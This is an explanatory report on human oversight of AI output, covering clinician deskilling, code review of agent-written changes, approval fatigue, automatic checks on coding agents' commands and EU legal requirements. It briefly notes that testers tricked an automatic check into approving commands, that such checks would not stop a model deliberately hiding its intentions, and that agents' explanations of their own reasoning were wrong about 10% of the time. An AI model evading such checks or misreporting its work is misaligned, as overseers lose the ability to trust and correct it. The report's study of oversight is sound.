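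The last error in the table took little expertise to spot, since a reader only had to compare the numbers with the paragraph about them. The correlations were about −0.005, essentially no relationship. The write-up explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean but never mentioned that the analysis had found neither to any meaningful degree. All eight experts missed this, as did everyone else. The experts' knowledge may have helped elsewhere, but it didn't lead them to make this comparison.

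Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypothesis-generating. They studied 20 people from one company, who rated their own expertise and worked under time pressure. The experts' understanding scores ranged from 0% to 100%, and with groups this small, a gap of 51% to 22% could be due to chance. The published catch counts don't separate experts from novices, so we can't tell from them how much expertise helped with the first five errors. The evidence is stronger for the errors that nobody caught. If one in five such professionals could catch an error under these conditions, the chance of all 20 missing it would be only about 1%.

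Although the study doesn't establish a minimum level of knowledge for reviewers, its interview questions make a reasonable test for anyone about to approve an analysis. A reviewer who can't explain where the label came from can't judge whether the model's accuracy means anything.

### Bainbridge's irony

If reviewers learn what they need by doing the work, giving the work to a machine may eventually leave nobody able to review it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, long before language models, in a paper about automated industrial plants. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her irony of automation, the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, which leaves the operator least prepared when it matters most. The argument has five steps:

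1. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator is left to watch the system and take over when it fails.
2. Skills fade without use. Someone who used to run the plant by hand may, after years of watching, be no better than a beginner.
3. Watching is a poor substitute for practice, and people watch badly when almost nothing happens.
4. The operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running does.
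5. The first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned before automation. Their successors never had the chance to learn them.

A surprising consequence is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

The argument applies to some reviewers more than others. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the software's alert still practises her skill. A manager who only approves an agent's finished work is much closer to Bainbridge's operator. Whether skills decline also depends on how fast people forget, which has to be measured.

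### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the software only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction.

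In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. Given the size of the samples, the real fall could plausibly have been from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years of experience.

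Other things changed besides the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the patients may have differed too. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also notes that they did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which can greatly affect how many adenomas they find.

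The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. In the same three months, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also lower than the 28.4% they had found without it earlier, though that difference may be due to chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, we would expect them to do at least as well as before when they had its help. A heavier workload or a change in patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI, but so would a general decline in attention that the software only partly made up for.

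Budzyń and colleagues use the same numbers to question how much AI helped in earlier trials, which compared colonoscopies with and without AI and credited the software with finding more adenomas. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, some of that apparent benefit may come from their weaker performance in the comparison group.

The fall may also have mattered less to patients than it appears, because the average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

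Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to work without the AI. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected support from a computer. A doctor who has only stopped looking carefully can start again without the retraining that a loss of skill would require.

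A Norwegian trial separates these possibilities better. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

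| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. That leaves room for some loss of skill, but not for one as large as the 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma in Poland. (The two measures aren't quite the same, since the Norwegian doctors estimated the size of polyps by eye and didn't wait for laboratory results.)

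Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software much, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

In a third study, Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were good at finding adenomas continued to improve in colonoscopies without AI, and the others didn't change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway, which could hide some harm caused by the AI.

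So the evidence that AI deskills experienced doctors is currently weak. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling except the Polish study. Neither of the other two studies found a decline.

### Never acquiring the skill

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI, but a trainee who uses AI from the first day may never learn to find them alone. This is the fifth step of Bainbridge's argument. An organisation could easily overlook the problem, because a trainee's work with AI may look as good as anyone's and, unlike experienced staff who lose a skill, she has no earlier results for comparison.

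*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI help affects learning in a randomised trial with programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at reading and debugging code that used it, which are skills a code reviewer needs. On average, they weren't significantly faster. Among those with AI help, people who handed over the coding learned least, while those who stayed mentally engaged, for instance by asking for explanations, learned about as well as people without AI.

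Half an hour of asking questions doesn't turn a novice into a reviewer, though. One designer in Ma and colleagues' study spent the whole session trying to understand the problem, asking, for example, how to treat employees who hadn't left by the time the data ended. He built almost nothing and afterwards couldn't recall the details of what he had asked about. Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need to practise a piece of knowledge about seven times before they master it.

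Experienced staff may need only enough practice to maintain their knowledge, but trainees need to do a good deal of the work themselves before they start approving an AI's work, even if the AI could do it faster.

### Can organisations accept the loss, or prevent it?

Not everyone thinks a lost skill is a problem. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, describe what happened there as "skill reallocation", in which people practise a part of a task less once a tool reliably does it, and turn their attention to other things. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths might put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about the growths. They compare AI to calculators and autopilots, and think the change becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the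 AI is missing or misleading.

People can lose many skills with little harm. A programmer who forgets the exact spelling of a command loses little, because the program will fail and she can look it up. But losing a skill matters more when a reviewer needs it to catch the AI's errors. To notice a growth that the software missed, a doctor needs much the same skill as she would without the software. If a hospital lets her lose that skill, it should stop relying on her to catch the software's errors.

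Another reply is that AI can teach. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but almost none of the gain remained after the AI was removed, once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors and used existing records. Together with Shen and Tamkin's trial, these results suggest that people can learn from AI but don't necessarily learn just by working with it.

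The most practical way for reviewers to keep their skills is to practise regularly without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the system switched off, in routine work or in simulations. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, so that good results with the software don't hide a decline without it. Two other doctors, Levartovsky and Kopylov, recommend similar sessions for trainees.

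This is sensible advice, but none of these studies tested it by comparing doctors who practised without AI with doctors who didn't. The Polish results are not encouraging. After the software arrived, doctors there still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more practice than most organisations would schedule. If their skills declined, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. If the fall was due to workload or a change in patients, the study gives no reason to doubt that practice works. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call for rigorous trials, first to find out whether the effect is real and then to develop ways of reducing it.

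### Reviewers whom the system outperforms

Keeping a reviewer's skills at their peak may not be enough if the AI is better than she is. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. The specialists supplied the solutions, and the organisers compared each system's final answers with them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and no hints, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

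At first Astra seemed to have done worse, because the organisers had marked several more of its answers wrong for not matching the specialists' solutions. When they checked more closely with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and Astra had been right in every one of these cases.

If the specialists had been reviewers who replaced Astra's answer with their own whenever the two differed, they would have corrected one wrong answer and spoiled several right ones. When only one answer in 50 is wrong, replacing a single right answer with a wrong one cancels the benefit of correcting the error. Looking for more knowledgeable reviewers would not help, since these were experts working on problems from their own fields.

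The specialists' solutions were still valuable because they showed the organisers which problems to re-examine, but a disagreement wasn't good evidence that the AI was wrong. When a reviewer in this position disagrees with the AI, she should recheck both answers before changing either. If she and the AI have made the same mistake, she will probably miss it, because nothing will prompt her to look again.

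A reviewer can also catch some errors without being better than the model at the calculation. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, got one wrong because it took its starting data from a related paper rather than using the different data given in the question. Anyone who carefully compared the question with the working could have noticed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used formulas for five-dimensional space-time in a problem about four dimensions, an error Chandra and colleagues think an expert would have found obvious. A reviewer needs some physics to see that the formulas don't fit, but she doesn't have to solve the equations.

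Physicists have traditionally acquired that knowledge by working on problems like these. Graduate students are often first assigned to adapt a published calculation to a new case, which has sometimes given them an original result. Chandra and colleagues think supervisors should now assign such problems only for the experience of working through them, and no longer for the answer. Students who skip that experience will find it harder to tell who is wrong in a disagreement, and may have to rely on AI critics to show them where a calculation went wrong.

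## How do programmers review AI-written code and agents' actions?

Even reviewers who know the subject and have the evidence need time to examine it. Reviewers have the least time in software, where AI has made code much faster to write but not much faster to understand. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Programmers already routinely reviewed one another's code, so their experience also shows what happens to an established form of review when the volume rises.

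### From a proposed change to a merge

Suppose an agent fixes a bug that stops some attachments from opening in an email program. The developer who gave it the task submits the fix as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. The pull request includes a description and shows the lines added or removed. A reviewer can learn from the description what the change is meant to do, but can't tell from it whether the code does that.

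Software then builds the program and runs automated tests. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) explains that these checks catch failed builds and trivial faults before a person spends time on them. But a test covers only the cases somebody thought of, and it can't show whether a simpler design would have been better.

Next, one or more other developers read the changed lines and write comments, and the author revises the code until they approve it. Reviewers can notice that a change solves the wrong problem or duplicates existing code, but they have to know a distant part of the program to foresee the change's effect on it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer whose team had merged an AI-written fix to its mail software. The fix solved the original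 problem but spoiled the way people look at their mail "like 99% of the time", and nobody noticed until after the merge.

The merge adds the change to the shared code. At this point software can detect that two people have edited the same lines, but not that edits to different lines are incompatible. Later tests or users' complaints reveal any remaining errors, and developers can then undo (“revert”) the change.

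Review used to take longer. In the 1970s, Michael Fagan of IBM introduced formal inspections, in which a trained moderator led a small team through the code in a meeting. Kamalı and colleagues report that these inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing. Modern reviewers read the code on their own and usually finish within a day.

### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

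METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (developers who decide what goes into a project) from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Most of these had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which changes were AI-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score was 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

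Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke something else. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Developers who later have to modify clumsy code will notice it even though users never would, so an organisation that wants to measure its catch rate must first decide whether to count such changes as wrong. The 68% figure is also a reason for caution, because competent reviewers often disagree about the same change, and one reviewer's rejection doesn't prove that there was an error.

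The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each model had a single attempt without feedback. Current models probably do better. OpenAI points out that tests can also reject a valid fix if they were written for a different one, though METR found this for only one of the 27 issues it checked.

### The company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise.

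The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The table combines this growth with the study's figures on review. The counts are approximate.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
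| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests with a human comment grew about as much as the number of reviewers, and the typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. People approved nearly nine tenths of the additional pull requests without comment or did not review them at all.

A reviewer may read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, so the number of comments understates how much real review took place. Company policy also accounted for some of the missing reviews. Automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and late in the period the company began to let software approve some changes.

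Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For people who run many agents at once, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%.

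### What a revert count misses

He and colleagues conclude from the flat revert rate only that quality did not drop suddenly. The company may still have lost something by reviewing less.

A count of reverted changes can miss errors that reviewers let through, because developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change, and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. Suppose a reviewer approves two faulty changes to a payroll program. One stops everybody from logging in, and the team reverts it within an hour. The other miscalculates holiday pay for part-time staff. A customer discovers this five months later, when a lot of other code depends on the change, so a developer writes a correction instead of reverting it, and the count includes only the first error.

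The company's records don't rule out errors like the one in holiday pay. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Reassuringly, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But this comparison leaves out fixes by other people and faults that surface later, and it can't detect code that works today but will be hard to modify.

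Even if quality did hold up, the study can't show why. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviewers may never have prevented many reverts.

### Hurried reviewers

Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One developer said of impatient code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Far more developers said these problems had grown since AI-written code arrived than said they had shrunk.

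Reviewers used to save time by reading a reliable colleague's code quickly and focusing on beginners' code. But when an agent may have written the code, the colleague's record is weak evidence of its quality, and one developer now reviews every pull request as closely as he would an intern's. Asking the author about a change has also become less useful. Among developers who could compare, 49% said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain a change, and 26% said it had become less common.

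Nearly half of developers (47%) said that descriptions now lacked necessary context less often, while 20% said this happened more often. Most (71%) also said they now concentrate more on design and intent, partly because AI tools deal with minor faults. That is a sensible use of limited attention, but a reviewer who looks mainly at the design can easily miss a small error such as a wrong condition. This matters because 40% said they encountered subtly incorrect code more often than before, and only 26% said less often.

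The survey collected opinions at one company and didn't measure how many errors anyone missed. Developers who used AI to help them review found it no easier to keep up, perhaps because those with the longest review queues were the first to try it.

### Four kinds of oversight and four shortcuts

Before a colleague sees an agent's code, the developer who gave it the task is supposed to check it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they do this. They found four kinds of oversight:

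- control in advance: the developer sets limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete;
- joint planning: the developer and the agent agree on an approach and divide the work into small pieces;
- monitoring: the developer watches the agent work and stops it if it goes wrong;
- review afterwards: the developer inspects and tests the result.

Planning work in small pieces makes the later review easier, because each piece affects fewer files and the developer can test it separately. Developers rarely monitored agents during the work. They talked most about reviewing it afterwards, and they often had to repeat that review. When they asked an agent to correct one thing, they felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else.

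To get through this work, developers took shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One read the plan and the result but said, "I don't care what it does in between". Another developer, however, estimated that an agent's explanation of its own reasons was wrong 10% of the time, even though the agent sounded as confident as usual.

Many developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit".

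With each shortcut, the programmer checks something quicker to review than the code, which is safe only if that check would reveal a mistake in the code. If an agent misunderstands the request, its plan, code and tests may all be consistent with one another and all be wrong.

One developer suggested relying entirely on tests. People would take full responsibility for making sure the tests captured everything the designers wanted, and nobody would read the code. This resembles the check on the Riemann Hypothesis, where people judged only the statement and left the proof to software. But unlike a formal proof, which covers every case, tests cover only a sample. METR's maintainers also objected to code for reasons that no test of its behaviour would reveal.

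Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Their interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, when these developers gave agents fairly small tasks. Developers who skim will probably miss more errors when an agent has worked alone for hours.

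### Why people approve without reading

Developers may also have to approve an agent's actions in advance. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every command and file change, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little harm, and asks before acting outside it. According to OpenAI, the user can approve just that action or all actions of that type for the session.

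Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, and one request in 2,000 is dangerous. If a developer spends 20 seconds on each, she spends over an hour a day reading them and finds something dangerous about once in ten working days. Approving every request immediately saves her that time and almost always does no harm, so she soon learns to approve without reading.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

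An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through. If their errors had been statistically independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, so real users may catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in the result. The experiment also didn't measure how often the automatic check would block harmless commands. Still, a person who misses most clearly dangerous commands is unlikely to do better with subtle ones.

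Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch them off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how users of OpenAI's agent gave it unrestricted access or wrote very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of users within OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which in effect lets the agent run any Python program. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval requests turned off.

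People who approve everything may still be paying attention. According to Blockchain News, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking each step and started intervening when something looked wrong. Default settings may explain part of the change, since the software asked for every approval unless users told it not to (The Greek Courier, 2026, reprinting Anthropic's account).

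### What the developers of agents changed

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate AI agent that approves or refuses Codex's requests in the user's place. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 Codex actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

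In August, Anthropic made a similar automatic check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Neither company presents its check as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers tricked its check into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it would not stop a model that deliberately hid its intentions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

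With so few requests left, people may actually read them. Anthropic's users seem to engage with more important questions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. But a user may reject a good plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

### Should people still read the code?

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, thinks human review of AI-written code has no future. He argues that review works only when the author and the reviewer work at similar speeds. A colleague can keep up with a careful developer, who writes a few hundred lines a day, but a language model writes that much in seconds. Reviewers who fall behind will cut corners and eventually approve everything. His rule is to "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", so he thinks AI should do the reviewing too.

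Some organisations already have opposing rules on whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that people must not review code. Guidelines from Debian, which develops an operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request.

Data from He and colleagues support Monperrus's account of what happens to reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled, while the typical reviewer's detailed reviews didn't increase. But a company chooses how much of AI's output to merge, so that output is not really infinite. The company could merge fewer changes or pay more people to review them. If AI does all the checking, it is also unclear who would notice the errors that the author and the reviewer share. And developers get more from review than a list of errors. One developer whom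 Newman and colleagues interviewed was reluctant to automate review because it was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changing the agents to reduce the same overload. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so their supervisors lose track. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, who mostly measure speed and accuracy, should give equal weight to whether a person can follow what an agent is doing. They want agents to pause at strategic moments and help the person catch up. They also want employers to teach people to recognise fatigue and to rotate them before their attention fails. They don't think testing can replace supervision, because nobody can list in advance every situation an agent will meet.

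They wrote a position paper and haven't tested the proposals together. Anthropic's experiment suggests that pauses will help only if they are rare. A small study outside programming gives the idea mixed support. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students for three months. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether their corrections made any difference. A new filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, but they still doubted that the work mattered.

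Neither side defends asking a person to confirm every command, but they disagree about who should read the code. A company can choose differently for different code. It could limit changes to its payment code to the number and size that its developers can follow, and leave a prototype to automated checks. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. Otherwise, individual reviewers decide which changes to skip whenever they run out of time.

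## What do laws that require human review demand, and what do they get?

If a bank uses AI to screen loan applicants, the law may require it to involve a person. In the European Union, two laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions about people in which no human takes part. The AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems from December 2027.

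### When does a person's part in a decision count?

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and an employee confirms the refusal. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators treat this as a ban, with exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has consented. The ban does not cover the bank's refusal if the employee's part in it counts as human involvement.

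*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), sets out the test for human oversight in the European guidelines. The oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, British guidance on law-enforcement data, sets much the same test and specifies that the reviewer should consider both the system's input data and its output.

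An employee probably passes this test if she opens the applicant's records and can grant the loan herself, but fails it if she confirms 200 refusals without opening a file. It is harder to judge an employee who reads every file but almost always follows the software. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

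The EU's Court of Justice made the test stricter in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that the court looked at the whole process of granting a loan. If the lender's final decision rests decisively on an earlier automated one, Article 22 can apply even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. On this reasoning, a reviewer who defers too much can make a reviewed decision count as an automated one. But outsiders can rarely tell how much a reviewer deferred, and Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for them to prove that a human really made the decision.

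The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22. The campaign group EDRi objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations on the final text come next.

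### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Systems used for sensitive purposes, such as credit scoring or deciding asylum claims, also count as high-risk.

Article 14 is mainly about the provider, the company that develops the system. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply it in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

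- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

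One rule goes further for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks keep the reviewers from influencing each other, but the system can still influence both because they start from the match it suggests, and a close resemblance that fools one may well fool the other. The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if two checks are considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those settings can deprive someone of their liberty.

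The table compares these duties with the four conditions for a useful check, with time and authority in separate rows.

| Condition | AI Act, Article 14 (provider) | AI Act, Article 26 (deployer) | GDPR, Article 22, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Knowledge of the system, but not of the subject | Necessary competence and training | Competence to change the decision |
| Evidence access | Help with interpreting the output | Not named | All the relevant data |
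| Independent judgement | Awareness of automation bias | Not named | More than a token gesture |
| Time | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Authority | Ability to override or stop the system | Necessary authority | Authority to change the decision |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | December 2027 or August 2028 | May 2018 |

All three texts cover authority, but none mentions time. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

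These provisions protect independent judgement only weakly. None requires reviewers to form their own view before seeing the AI's, and awareness alone may do little. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice misled even physicians trained in AI use.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the AI Act's human review requirements to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products, after delays in preparing the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a company that installs hiring software in mid-2027 could keep using it for years without meeting the requirements. For public authorities the exemption is temporary, and they and their suppliers have until August 2030 to comply.

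The same amendment weakened a more general duty on organisations that develop or use AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### Authority on paper

A benefits officer who reviews an AI's decisions on claims might need 20 minutes to read a file properly, while her manager expects 80 decisions in an eight-hour day. If she reads 20 files with care, she has 80 seconds for each of the other 60. Her power to override any decision does little for those 60 claimants, because she doesn't have time to read their files properly.

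Some reviewers have even less time. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) gives the example of social media moderators working for subcontractors, who have seconds to judge whether a post flagged by software is harmful.

Other reviewers, like the clerks in Poland's job centres, have reason to fear the consequences of disagreeing. The EDPS points out that a reviewer may also avoid disagreeing in case the system is right. She can blame the software if she follows it into a mistake, but she alone is responsible if she wrongly overrides it.

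An employer can have this effect without threatening anyone. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out. A legal power to override the AI won't make a decision fairer if the reviewer has learned that her employer wants something else.

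People who oversee a whole system can also lack authority. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

It is harder to show that a particular reviewer had real power to decide but gave it up. In 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, while officers kept the final decision. According to the EDPS, officers frequently followed the tool, and critics worried that it had in effect become the decision-maker, but this doesn't establish that the officers judged badly. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation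 in 95% of cases. Like the Polish override rate, this figure doesn't show how often police had good reason to agree and how often they simply deferred.

### Who must guard against automation bias?

The AI Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but the bias arises among the deployer's staff. Laux and Ruschemeier compare the law with psychological research on the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the instructions and the screen on which the reviewer sees the output, while the deployer controls her workload, her training and much of her working environment. A provider could design an excellent screen and still be unable to stop a bank from giving each employee 300 cases a day.

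Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that both providers and deployers of AI systems should be responsible for making reviewers aware of automation bias. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose competent and trained reviewers, and they argue that, read together with Article 14, it also requires deployers to make those reviewers aware of the bias. They call this reading plausible, but a court might disagree.

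Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider doesn't meet the "awareness" requirement just by putting a sentence about over-reliance in the manual. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so on their reading the provider must also find out whether its warnings work.

A provider could also overdo this duty. If the software constantly warns that its output may be wrong, reviewers will catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. These false overrides harm the deployer, as well as the applicant who is denied a loan that the software rightly recommended. The Act doesn't mention the opposite bias, a tendency to distrust algorithms even when they are more accurate than people. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest this may be because lawmakers prefer mistakes that people make on their own to mistakes that they adopt from a machine.

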